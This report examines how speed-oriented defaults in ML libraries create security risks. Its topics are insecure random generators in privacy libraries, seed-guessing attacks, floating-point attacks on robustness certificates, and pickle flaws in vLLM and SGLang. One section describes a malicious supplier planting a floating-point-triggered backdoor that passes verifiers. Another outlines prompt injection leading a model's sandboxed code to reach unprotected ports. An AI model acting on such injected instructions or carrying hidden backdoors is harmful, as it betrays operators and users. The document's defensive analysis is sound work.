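Meta AI's *Introducing Opacus* (2020), which announced the PyTorch library for private training, listed a "cryptographically safe" random number generator under "Safety" and described it as running at high speed on the GPU. The generator came from torchcsprng, an extension that PyTorch's developers had announced a week earlier. In that announcement, PyTorch (2020) acknowledged that the Mersenne Twister and Philox perform well but are unsuitable for cryptography. Like Philox, torchcsprng generates numbers from a counter, but it encrypts the counter with AES, a standard full-strength cipher.

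An early release of Opacus made torchcsprng optional. The changelog gives no reason, but the FAQ says the secure generator is opt-in because of the "large performance hit" mentioned in the first section. The default is `secure_mode=False` in Opacus' current reference page, *Privacy Engine*. The FAQ still calls the setting by its older name, `secure_rng`.

The maintainers' advice to switch to the secure generator for the final training run has become hard to follow because torchcsprng's ready-made builds are outdated. piwheels' *torchcsprng* page dates the latest release, version 0.2.1, to 25 March 2021. PyTorch offers builds only for Python 3.6 to 3.9 and lists compatibility only up to PyTorch 1.8.0. Opacus has since raised its minimum to PyTorch 1.13, so none of the listed builds matches a recent version of Opacus. The source code changed as late as December 2024, according to ecosyste.ms,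 a site that tracks open-source projects, but the project had 28 open issues.

In another forum thread, *Dependencies for `csprng` becoming untenable?*, a developer wanted to use PyTorch 2.0 but found that torchcsprng still required version 1.8.1. Opacus displayed a "pretty loud warning" whenever the secure generator was off. A second user could not install the package on an Apple laptop or on Google's Colab service. Prabhu and colleagues got it working with PyTorch 2.8 and Opacus 1.5.4 by building it from source. Developers willing to do the same can still use secure mode, but the package's lack of maintenance may now deter more of them than the slowdown.

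### Thirteen libraries compared

Prabhu and colleagues examined the generators and seeds in 13 machine-learning frameworks, supporting libraries, privacy libraries and federated-learning platforms. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each computes an update, and a server combines the updates and sends back the result. The table shows the six projects that offer differential privacy.

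| Project | Default generator | Source of the seed | Secure generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacus | PyTorch's | operating system | opt-in |
| TensorFlow Privacy | TensorFlow's | operating system for DP-SGD, system time for noise added by a server | none |
| JAX Privacy | JAX's | the developer | none |
| Diffprivlib | unclear | operating system | available |
| FedML-AI | PyTorch's | operating system | none |
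| TensorFlow Federated | TensorFlow's | system time | none |

For Diffprivlib, the paper's text describes the secure source as the normal choice, but its table marks NumPy's fast generator as the default.

Only Opacus has a default generator that is documented as having been chosen for speed. JAX requires developers to supply seeds because its designers wanted reproducible results. A developer who uses 42 as the seed and publishes the code effectively publishes the noise too. The person who replied in the forum thread about Opacus called TensorFlow Privacy's generator "a pragmatic choice", since TensorFlow has no built-in CSPRNG. This is an odd position for TensorFlow Privacy, because the paper by McMahan and colleagues that describes the library's design requires a CSPRNG. A user named Gonzalo raised the problem with TensorFlow Privacy's developers and cited Opacus as a library that "uses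 a secure RNG", although Opacus does so only when the user turns that option on.

The seed can be a bigger weakness than the algorithm. TensorFlow Federated gets its noise from TensorFlow Privacy, with a seed based on the server's clock that increases predictably each round. Suppose that a malicious participant can work out to within 10 seconds when the server started. The clock counts microseconds, so the number of possible seeds is

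10 × 1,000,000 = 10⁷ ≈ 2²³

or about 23 bits' worth. The participant generates the noise for each seed and subtracts it from the update the server sent. A wrong guess leaves the original noise in place and adds more, whereas the right guess removes it. In an update with thousands of numbers, the difference is easy to see. The participant can then calculate the noise for every other round as well. Prabhu and colleagues describe this attack but do not report carrying it out. Replacing Philox with a CSPRNG would not prevent it if the seed still came from the clock.

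### The case for the fast default

In the federated example, the attacker receives every noisy update. If a company trains a model on its own servers, outsiders see at most the finished model, and often only its outputs. Someone with the finished weights and the seed might still be able to subtract the run's total noise. But this would leave the sum of the gradients from thousands of steps, which reveals much less about one person than the gradients from a single step.

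Developers also train and discard many trial models while looking for good settings. Those runs don't need secure noise as long as the trial models stay private. Opacus' advice is reasonable here, although it relies on developers to remember to turn secure noise on. Neither Prabhu and colleagues nor Dahiya and colleagues report a case in which someone recovered training data because a privacy library used its default generator.

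However, PyTorch's default CPU generator is vulnerable to a practical attack in image-generation software. This software gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* that the finished picture still slightly resembles its starting noise, so an attacker can generate the noise for each possible seed and look for the best match. The generator, a Mersenne Twister, uses only the last 32 bits of a seed, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities.

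The researchers tested the attack on 50 pictures from CivitAI, a site where people share generated images, and found the correct seed every time. Each search took about 140 minutes on two Intel server processors. The reference program for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 chose from only 100,000 seeds, and they recovered all 1,000 seeds they tested from it in about 85 seconds each.

The attack was meant to reconstruct prompts, which some people sell. The team's program tries many combinations of style phrases with the recovered seed and keeps those that come closest to the original picture. The attacker has to know which model and settings produced the picture. Knowing the seed helped only modestly, since using a wrong seed lowered the similarity scores by about 5% on average.

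The attack shows how quickly someone can search through seeds, although it is unrelated to differential privacy. The prototype tested about 500,000 seeds per second. At that rate, testing the ten million seeds in the federated example would take 20 seconds, although the speed would differ with another generator. The 32-bit limit could also affect FedML-AI, which takes its noise from PyTorch's CPU generator. The operating system provides a properly random seed, but the generator uses only 32 bits of it. A participant who saw a noisy update could in principle try every 32-bit value, though they would also have to work out how many random numbers the program had already used.

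Speed is a weak argument for keeping the fast generator in image software. When Mächtle and colleagues replaced it with ChaCha20, a secure alternative, generating the noise took about eight times as long. But noise generation accounted for at most 0.037% of the time needed to make a picture. A 512 × 512 picture needs about 65,000 random numbers, generated once, whereas private training needs a new one for every model parameter at every step.

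The replacement has to accept seeds so that users can recreate a picture and then adjust the prompt. torchcsprng would not solve the problem because its seeded version uses the Mersenne Twister. Hugging Face, whose Diffusers library is vulnerable in some configurations, acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change. Easy Diffusion's developers discussed the problem with the researchers, and the other projects had not replied by the time of the paper.

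### RNGGuard and the limits of testing

Prabhu and colleagues developed RNGGuard to replace insecure generators without waiting for each library's maintainers. It first scans a library's source code for functions that use random numbers, directly or through other functions. The developer then imports RNGGuard at the start of a program, before the library itself, and it swaps those functions for its own versions in memory. It has two modes:

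- In static mode, it follows fixed rules. It provides a generator seeded by the operating system wherever the program hasn't specified one, and a CSPRNG for differential privacy.
- In dynamic mode, it also tests the random numbers while the program runs. It compares samples of 100 with the expected distribution and issues a warning if a deviation that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

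The team measured both modes by training a small image classifier on an NVIDIA A30 GPU. One pass through the data with Opacus normally took 55 seconds. Static mode added 16.5% to that time, and dynamic mode with full testing added 650%. When RNGGuard ran its tests in the background and checked only every tenth sequence, the pass took 108 seconds, about twice the normal time. In ordinary training without differential privacy, static mode raised the time from 15 to 22 seconds.

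The 16.5% slowdown is the closest measure of Opacus' "large performance hit". It includes RNGGuard's own overhead, so secure mode alone presumably slowed training less in this test. That seems modest for a final training run, but it was measured on one small model and may not apply to larger ones.

The compute-heavy tests in dynamic mode also don't address the weakness of the defaults. The Mersenne Twister passes such tests because its numbers have the right distribution, even though they are predictable. The tests are useful for finding errors or tampering, but properly random numbers also fail about one test in a hundred, so a long run will produce false alarms.

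Tools that audit differential privacy can also miss an insecure generator, so a clean audit isn't evidence that the generator is secure. DeltaSiege, for example, runs a procedure many times on two datasets that differ in one record and checks whether the outputs differ more than ε and δ allow. Prabhu and colleagues applied it to Opacus' noise with six combinations of ε and δ, ten times each. With Opacus' protection against floating-point attacks turned on, the tool reported violations in 36 of 60 runs with the secure generator and 32 of 60 with the insecure one. Without that protection, it reported violations in 59 and 60 runs, respectively. The choice of generator made no meaningful difference because DeltaSiege tests only the outputs and doesn't try to predict the noise.

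### Floating-point flaws are a separate problem

The violations DeltaSiege does find come from how computers store numbers. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so there are gaps between the values a computer can represent. After the software adds noise, some results may be possible with one person's data but impossible without it, and a single such result can reveal that their data was included. This happens even if the noise comes from a perfect source of randomness.

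Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, exploited this flaw against models trained with DP-SGD and reported success rates of up to 92.56%. They also found that the time a program takes to generate some kinds of noise can reveal how large the noise is. Timing attacks on a private sum succeeded in up to 99.65% of cases.

Opacus' secure mode also partly protects against the floating-point attack. According to NHS England's *Opacus' secure mode*, it draws Gaussian noise four times instead of once and combines the results, which raises the work needed for the attack to about 2¹⁵⁹ steps. The same setting turns on both this protection and the secure generator, so a developer who leaves it off for speed loses both. Some of the slowdown must come from the extra draws rather than from the secure generator.

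### Robustness certificates and tampered generators

Random noise can also support a guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter a model's answer. In randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the classifier's most common answer. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the second most common has probability p_B, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

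R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius R is about 0.58. The software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so there is typically a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

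The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian. Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy, by changing at most one bit of each 64-bit number. That bit determines whether the noise is positive or negative. In the strongest version of the attack, all the noise was positive, so the copies covered only some of the possible changes to the image.

The team tested the attack on 500 small photographs and, where the predicted class stayed the same, compared the certified radius before and after the attack. The radius grew to more than 1.5 times its true size for 28% of these images and more than doubled for 18%. Earlier research found that an attacker who could change an image by up to twice the true radius could fool a smoothed classifier 53% of the time. The team also reports that the randomness tests recommended by the US standards agency NIST, with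 their default settings, failed to detect the attack.

In the most extreme case, the radius was 81 times too large, but the true radius for that image was so small that it guaranteed almost nothing. With the team's settings of σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, the method can't certify a radius above about 0.8, so the true radius was at most about 0.01.

The attack requires someone to have tampered with the generator, for instance by altering NumPy or controlling the cloud service that supplies the noise. Dahiya and colleagues cite the precedent of Dual EC, a generator with a backdoor from the US National Security Agency that the security company RSA made the default in its encryption library. *GPM* (2025) describes a way to plant undetectable backdoors in differential privacy. None of this is evidence against NumPy's unmodified generator, PCG64, which is not cryptographically secure but produces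 numbers with the distribution that the formula for R needs.

A predictable generator could still cause trouble if attackers knew the seed in advance. The 0.1% error rate assumes that the noise is independent of the input, but these attackers could search for an input that happens to do well on exactly those 10,000 noisy copies and so receives an unwarranted certificate. Dahiya and colleagues did not test this attack. Using a fresh secret seed for each certificate would make the search much harder.

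## Do low-precision arithmetic and skipped checks create security problems?

Libraries also save time by rounding numbers more coarsely and skipping checks for invalid values. These shortcuts usually make answers slightly less accurate or impossible to reproduce exactly. That makes testing and incident investigation harder but does little to help an attacker. The best-documented attacks are on the robustness certificates introduced in the previous section.

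### TF32 and a reversed default

PyTorch normally stores numbers in single precision, or FP32. Each number has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and 23 for the significand, which holds about seven decimal digits. TensorFloat-32 (TF32), which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation of GPUs, keeps the eight exponent bits but only ten bits of the significand, or about three decimal digits. The GPU rounds numbers to TF32 before multiplying them, then adds up the products in FP32. NVIDIA says the A100's throughput is eight times as high with TF32 as with FP32.

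PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* reports a test on the same chip, which multiplied two 10,240 × 10,240 matrices of random numbers.

| | FP32 | TF32 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.11 s | 0.016 s |
| Largest error | 0.0031 | 0.1747 |
| Largest error relative to the average result | 0.0039% | 0.22% |

TF32 was about seven times as fast, and its largest error was about 56 times as large.

From version 1.7, PyTorch used TF32 by default for matrix products and convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image. The developers explained in *PyTorch and TensorFloat32* that they chose this default because TF32 performed better and NVIDIA had evidence that many networks still trained successfully with it. Stosic's results in *Training Neural Networks with Tensor Cores* support the second reason. Over 60 random seeds, the image classifier DenseNet201 had a mean accuracy of 77.53% with FP32 and 77.54% with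 TF32.

Other programs lost accuracy with TF32. Multiplying 1 by 1.0001 as matrices returned exactly 1, because the next number above 1 that TF32 can represent is about 1.001. Multiplying by the identity matrix, which should leave values unchanged, altered them. Some physics and chemistry models, which rely on exact mathematical properties such as conservation laws, gave significantly worse results. NVIDIA itself turned TF32 off in its version of the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA.

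In version 1.12, PyTorch's developers gave up a large speedup by switching TF32 off by default for matrix products, mainly so that users would know which arithmetic they were getting. They left it on for convolutions, which had caused few if any of the complaints. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) still lists these defaults. As with torchvision's resizing, the stated reasons did not involve attackers.

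NVIDIA's ready-made PyTorch container overrides PyTorch's default and turns TF32 back on for matrix products, according to *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide from the medical-imaging library MONAI.

PyTorch has other shortcuts besides TF32. When it multiplies matrices in BF16, a 16-bit format, it lets the GPU round some partial sums to 16 bits by default for speed. According to the documentation, this kind of rounding can occasionally produce infinity even when the correct result would have fitted in the format. In PyTorch's benchmark of a similar shortcut for FP16, another 16-bit format, the largest matrix product took 6.2 milliseconds with the shortcut and 9.7 without it. One of PyTorch's implementations of attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to each other, favours accuracy instead. By default, it converts 16-bit inputs to 32 bits, although this uses more memory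 and may be slower.

Attackers gain little directly from these defaults. They don't control the rounding, and Stosic's results suggest that rounding hardly affects ordinary classifiers. The documented harm is to people whose calculations need more than three digits of precision.

### Answers that depend on other people's requests

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. FP32 has no room for the last digit of 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. As a result,

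(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A language model adds up thousands of products for almost every number it computes. The GPU divides these sums among its cores, and the fastest way to divide them depends on how many requests are in the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on whether the engine processes it alone or with 30 others. According to PyTorch's documentation, one item's result in a batched multiplication need not exactly match the result of multiplying that item separately. The library's developers chose not to process the items one by one "for efficiency reasons".

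These differences usually affect only the last digits. But if two candidates for the next token are almost tied, those digits can determine which is chosen. All the later text depends on that choice, so two answers can diverge completely, even if the operator has set the engine to always pick the most probable token.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a study of this effect and concluded that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size. Servers that use CPUs or Google's TPU chips have the same problem. Many engineers had blamed GPU cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the lab's objection that a typical run of a language model contains no operation whose result depends on that order.

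*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an account of the research by the software company Morph, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Rewriting the GPU code to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all the runs match. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, or roughly a third more GPU time for the same work, though the figure will vary with the model and the hardware.

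An attacker who floods a shared server with requests can change the size of other users' batches, but can't choose the direction of the rounding errors. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) cite an experiment in which reordering the operations was enough to create adversarial examples. To do the same to another user's request, an attacker would need control over the order of additions and an input for which the model's output was already close to changing.

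The larger problem is that harmful answers become harder to investigate. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 runs of a prompt. An engineer who replays the prompt 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the answer again, and may wrongly conclude that the user made it up or that a later update fixed the fault. With a fixed order of additions, the first replay would reproduce the answer, provided the model, software, hardware and settings were the same and the engine either picked the most probable token or reused the original random seed.

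### Rounding errors inside certificates

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to find its certified radius, but other methods calculate the radius directly. The proofs for these direct methods usually assume exact arithmetic, although the software has to round.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, turned this mismatch into an attack. The simplest target is a linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and answers according to the sign of the result. The certified radius is the distance from x to the point where the sign changes:

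R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If rounding makes the computed R slightly too large, some inputs inside the certified radius receive a different answer. The attack looks for one as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the smallest change will alter the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier, the weights give this direction. For a neural network, the attack approximates the network near the input by a linear one and repeats the calculation as it moves.
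2. Move the input in that direction by the full certified radius.
3. Try many nearby inputs that differ only in the last digits, and keep any that change the answer but still count as inside the radius.

The success rate should be zero, or close to zero for randomised smoothing. The researchers tested random classifiers and several models that recognise handwritten digits.

| Target | Success rate |
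|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% |
| Linear classifiers trained on digits | up to 23.24% |
| Very small neural network, checked with the verifier β-CROWN | 2.6% |
| Ordinary small neural network, checked with an optimisation program | 15.83% |
| Randomised smoothing | up to 21.11% |

These rates come from a lenient test. The researchers measured the size of each change with ordinary arithmetic, so rounding could make a change look smaller than it was. They also ran a strict test on the linear classifiers, which ruled out this error. The success rate fell to about 5% for the random classifiers and at most 0.16% for those trained on digits. In the strict test, attacks succeeded against only 11 of the 45 trained classifiers.

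The attack disproves the guarantees as stated, but it doesn't make the models much easier to fool. In one example, the rounding error was in the 13th decimal place. An attacker who may change an image by R could usually change it by slightly more, and the certificate doesn't cover changes larger than R. The flaw matters most where people rely on the certificate itself, for instance as formal evidence that a system meets a safety requirement.

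Subtracting a small safety margin from R does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the data and the model. The researchers produced errors as large as 1,000 with extreme values, and they found attacks that still worked after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds the bounds outwards at every step. The lower bound is then reported for R. This method reduced the attacks' success rate against the random linear classifiers to zero in both tests.

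*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already reported errors of this kind. Jia and Rinard first adjusted the brightness of test images to make them easier to attack, whereas Jin and colleagues attacked unaltered images.

None of this depends on a particularly fast setting. Jin and colleagues calculated the certificates for linear classifiers in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and ran their neural networks on a V100, a GPU too old for TF32. The underlying fault is that the certification software ignores rounding, though coarser formats would presumably leave larger gaps.

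### Models that change after verification

Szász and colleagues describe a more serious attack, in which the model's supplier is malicious. A verifier proves properties of the model as if it computed with exact numbers, but users run a version that rounds. The supplier can use that difference as a hidden trigger.

The sums above could serve as such a trigger. In exact arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1, but in FP32 it is 0 if the computer works from left to right. A supplier could build this calculation into a network so that the model behaves properly when the result is 1 and gives wrong answers when it is 0. The computer's arithmetic would trigger this backdoor, whereas most backdoors are triggered by a particular input. A verifier that considers only exact arithmetic would approve the model, and the harmful behaviour would appear once a customer ran it in FP32.

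The researchers built networks that detect the precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested failed to catch them. They also proved that the problem affects the standard methods in general. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, since the customer's copy of the model still rounds. The researchers suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution because it keeps rounding errors within known limits.

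The attacker has to supply the model and know enough about the machine it will run on. Widely used defaults probably make the machine's settings easier to predict, since someone who knows the customer's library and GPU can often guess the precision. A network could presumably detect TF32 in the same way, although the paper's argument doesn't depend on that format. Developers who download models from strangers and rely on a formal proof of robustness have the most reason to worry. Few developers rely on such proofs, and a malicious supplier can use simpler attacks when nobody verifies the model.

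### Invalid indices and infinite values

A ten-element array has positions 0 to 9. If a program tries to read position 11, NumPy stops with an error, but JAX returns the last element. If a program tries to write to a position outside the array, JAX skips the write. JAX gives no warning in either case.

JAX does not raise an error when code indexes outside an array's bounds. JAX's *The Sharp Bits* explains that raising an error from code running on a GPU or similar chip "can be difficult or impossible", so the library has to do something else. Speed may also have influenced the design, but that is only an inference.

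JAX's behaviour is much safer than that of a language such as C, where reading past the end of an array can reveal whatever is stored next to it in memory, and writing there can let an attacker take over the program. JAX stays within the array, so the danger is a wrong value. For example, a hypothetical recommendation service might store one row of data per customer and, because of a bug in the application, use the row number from each request without checking it. Anyone who sent a number that was too high would then receive recommendations based on the last customer's data. NumPy would raise an error instead.

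Developers can set the value JAX returns for invalid positions. One option is NaN ("not a number"), which tends to spread through later calculations and so makes the mistake easier to notice. A commenter in Lightrun's copy of a GitHub discussion, *jax.numpy array indexing has different out of bounds behavior to numpy*, also recommends checkify, an opt-in JAX tool that can catch such errors. In the same discussion, a user reported in 2019 that requesting position 13 of a ten-element array returned the element at position 3. JAX's response to invalid positions has therefore changed over time, and the documentation advises developers to treat the outcome as undefined.

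PyTorch's missing check for infinity and NaN could be more useful to an attacker. The external libraries behind its linear algebra functions are not guaranteed to handle inputs that contain these values. According to PyTorch's documentation, such inputs may produce invalid results, raise an error or crash the program with a segmentation fault. Finite inputs can also produce infinity. In FP32, PyTorch computes the length of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰) as infinite because squaring 10²⁰ exceeds the format's range, although the correct length of about 1.4 × 10²⁰ would fit.

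If a server passes users' numbers to one of these functions, someone might be able to crash it by sending very large values. The documentation describes the crash as a possibility but doesn't report any actual attack. It recommends calling `torch.isfinite()` first, which requires an extra pass over the data. PyTorch's developers don't give that extra work as their reason for leaving the check to the user.

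### Fast-math packages

A package unrelated to mathematics can also switch a developer's program to faster, less accurate arithmetic. *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!* (moyix, 2022) describes how the security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt investigated an odd warning that appeared when he loaded a language model. Some part of his program had set the processor to treat subnormals as zero. Subnormals are the nonzero numbers closest to zero, below about 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude in FP32, and processors have traditionally handled them slowly.

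The problem came from gevent, a networking library. Its developers had compiled it with `-Ofast`, which makes programs faster partly by turning on another option, `-ffast-math`. When a program loaded a library built this way, startup code in the library changed the processor's settings for the whole program, including code other people had written. gevent's developers had tried to turn fast math off, but `-Ofast` overrode their instruction.

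Dolan-Gavitt then scanned about 2.4 million compiled libraries from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. He found the startup code in 5,830 of them, which belonged to 49 packages. More than 2,500 other packages could load one of the 49, and those had at least 9.7 million downloads in the previous month. Many of the 49 were scientific programs, whose developers may well have wanted the speed. Others appeared to include the code by mistake. Several database and monitoring packages had copied their build settings from gevent and had no obvious use for fast arithmetic.

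Losing such tiny numbers makes no difference to most machine-learning models, and JAX treats them as zero on some hardware. But some numerical methods do not converge without them.

Dolan-Gavitt also showed how the change could create a security hole. His demonstration, *The ffast and the Furious* (2022), is a small drawing program with space for 128 pixels, numbered 0 to 127. The program rounds a position up to a whole number and subtracts it from 128 to get a pixel number. Position 0 would give pixel 128, which doesn't exist, so the program uses pixel 127 for any position below the smallest number above zero. Once a fast-math library is loaded, the processor treats that smallest number as zero. Position 0 is then no longer below it, so the program writes just past the end of the memory set aside for the pixels.

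Attackers often exploit such overflows to take over programs, but Dolan-Gavitt called his example "admittedly contrived" and did not identify a real program with the flaw. An attacker would need a target that bases a safety decision on subnormal numbers and also loads one of these libraries.

Compiler developers have since removed the cause. From version 13, GCC no longer adds the startup code to shared libraries, which other programs load. LLVM's *Clang 19.1.0 Release Notes* announce the same change for Clang, the other major open-source compiler. Clang's developers also deprecated `-Ofast`, calling it "somewhat misleading" as an optimisation level. Library developers can still enable the old behaviour in Clang, and packages built with older compilers keep it until someone rebuilds them.

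It is unclear how much speed the old behaviour still provided. In a discussion of the Clang change quoted by Knight (2024), one developer wrote that there had been no performance reason to treat subnormals as zero since about 2011. Another replied that doing so could still make a significant difference in some cases.

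## How do library defaults reach finished products?

gevent's compiler settings spread to several database packages because developers copied its build settings. Other defaults travel in similar ways. A company that builds an AI product rarely works with PyTorch or OpenCV alone. It usually starts from a serving engine or a higher-level library, whose developers may have kept an underlying library's defaults, copied code from another project, or published an installation guide with settings of their own. The people who run the product may never see the page on which the original maintainers explain the risk.

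### Building on PyTorch's distributed features

Large models often run on several GPUs or machines at once. PyTorch's `torch.distributed` package lets the processes involved find each other, exchange data and call functions in one another. One of its components, TCPStore, is a shared table where each process can store information for the others to read.

PyTorch's developers left authorization and encryption out of its distributed package "for performance reasons". According to the *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0, the package accepts connections from anywhere and runs whatever work it receives without checking it, so anyone on the network can run their own code with the same rights as the user who started PyTorch. On a server that answers customers' questions, that would probably be enough to copy the model, read the prompts or change the answers. TensorFlow's developers describe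 their own distributed server in nearly identical terms and give the same reason.

Neither team says how much time the protections would take. Encryption could add a lot, because the machines exchange large amounts of data at every training step. Checking a password should add far less, since it could happen once, when a connection opens.

vLLM uses `torch.distributed` even when it runs on a single machine. In their current security guide, vLLM's maintainers repeat PyTorch's warning and describe all traffic between a deployment's machines as insecure by default. They also point out that TCPStore normally listens on every network interface. A server may have one interface for a private network and another for the internet, so a service meant for the first can be reachable through the second.

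A PyTorch default caused a serious vulnerability in vLLM, which vLLM's developers fixed in version 0.8.5. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) describes the flaw, which was in a feature for moving cached keys and values between machines. Operators could set a private address with `--kv-ip`, and vLLM's developers intended the service to be reachable only there. But PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and made TCPStore listen on all interfaces. vLLM's own code then loaded incoming messages with pickle, so anyone who could reach the port could take over the server.

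The record lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10, although it affected only operators who used this transfer method with vLLM's older engine. Three parties found the flaw independently and reported the listening behaviour to PyTorch's developers, who said it was intentional. vLLM's developers therefore wrote a workaround that forces TCPStore to use the private address.

The current guide gives operators several pieces of advice:

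- Put the machines on an isolated network, and set `VLLM_HOST_IP` to a specific address instead of relying on the default.
- Block all incoming connections except those to the port of the API server.
- Add encryption from outside, for example with IPsec, if regulations require it. Isolating the network does not count as encryption.
- Don't rely on the API key alone. vLLM checks it only for some web addresses, so a stranger can still send prompts through `/invocations` and may be able to pause the server or replace the model's weights. A proxy in front of vLLM should pass on only the addresses that customers need.

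A firewall also can't stop an attack that starts behind it. vLLM has a tool, off unless an operator turns it on, that lets a model write and run Python code in a container, a partly separated environment on the same machine. By default, the container can still use the network. If a prompt injection led the model to write malicious code, that code might reach the unprotected `torch.distributed` ports from inside the firewall. The guide describes this risk but does not report an actual case.

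vLLM takes over a similar assumption from Ray, a framework for spreading work across machines. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on all of it. vLLM's developers accept this and, in one multi-machine mode, copy most of the main process's environment variables to every worker, including passwords and access keys stored there. Operators who trust some machines less than others have to list the variables that should stay behind.

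### Copied code and the ShadowMQ flaws

In November 2025, the security company Oligo published its findings about an unsafe way of passing messages that it had found in six AI projects. Its researchers had noticed the pattern the year before in Meta's Llama Stack, which used the messaging library ZeroMQ to connect its processes. ZeroMQ's Python version includes a function called `recv_pyobj()`, which does two things:

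1. It waits for a message from the network.
2. It passes the message straight to pickle, which carries out any instructions in the data.

Llama Stack did not check who sent messages, so an attacker who could reach the socket (the open connection point) could send instructions instead of data. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for this flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

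Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in other projects. The table shows how their developers responded, up to the report's publication.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | replaced pickle with JSON, a plain text format |
| vLLM | moved users to a new engine without the flaw |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | added a check of each message's origin |
| Modular Max Server | replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
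| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | no fix |
| SGLang | incomplete fixes |

NVIDIA's check uses a method called HMAC. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message with the wrong code.

Oligo counts vLLM's flaw as fixed. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), which reproduces the advisory from vLLM's maintainers, they chose not to repair the old engine because it had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and the repair would have required extensive changes. They advised anyone still using it across several machines to do so on a secure network. The flaw was also harder to exploit than Oligo's summary suggests. The vulnerable machines connected to the main server instead of accepting incoming connections, so an attacker first had to take over that server or redirect its traffic.

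The evidence of copying is strong for two projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo does not trace the code in the other projects in its report. Some of their developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

Oligo blames a culture in which "performance is king" and developers borrow each other's architecture to keep up. That may explain why whole files moved between projects, but not why they contained pickle. The best evidence suggests that developers used pickle for convenience. vLLM's *Use pickle for serializing EngineCoreRequest* (2024) switched some messages in the new engine from msgspec to pickle because msgspec could not handle certain image objects. A reviewer compared the two versions on an H100. In the published run, the average time to first token rose from 221 to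 235 milliseconds, while throughput barely changed. After repeated runs, the reviewer put the overall loss at about 1% and accepted it.

Pickle was therefore the slower option. vLLM's developers were discussing separate code from the code that Oligo reported, so their discussion doesn't explain why they made the same choice in the old engine. One developer called the change "a good temporary solution", and the team later replaced it. In the current code (vLLM's *serial utils*), the engine unpickles such messages only if the operator turns on the `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION` setting.

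SGLang's developers have had more trouble removing the pattern. In March 2026, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026) proposed a restricted version of pickle that rejects objects known to be dangerous. A maintainer asked for timings to check that it wouldn't slow the engine. The restriction added 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, so a server handling 1,000 messages per second would lose at most 0.05% of one processor core's time. The maintainer agreed that this was negligible.

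Another maintainer then showed that an attacker could get around the restriction and predicted a "game of cat and mouse" if the team kept extending its lists. The team discussed two replacements. msgpack cannot carry instructions, but it doesn't support PyTorch's tensors, so the developers would have to write conversion code for each component. With HMAC they could keep the existing message format, but every machine would need the secret key. They postponed the decision and kept the restricted loader only for a script that replays saved crash data. The delay was mainly due to the extra programming work the safer designs needed, and processor time had little to do with it.

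CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, recorded that SGLang 0.5.10 addressed the flaws behind this proposal. In July it published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), which describes the same pattern in a different part of the engine. No patch existed at the time. The developers had begun to move to msgpack, but the setting that controls the change, `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, still selected pickle by default. Two weeks later, CERT/CC reported six more vulnerabilities, one of which bypassed the restricted loader, as the maintainer had predicted. The December 2026 edition of SGLang's *Environment Variables*, written for version 1.0 or later, does not list the setting, so the current default is unclear.

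The number of servers at risk is also uncertain. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some clearly belonging to AI services. But ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library, and Oligo did not say how many of those sockets led to vulnerable code. One of SGLang's maintainers argued in the March discussion that the flaws are less severe than their official descriptions suggest, because operators usually run the engine inside a guarded data centre.

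### Image libraries inside other software

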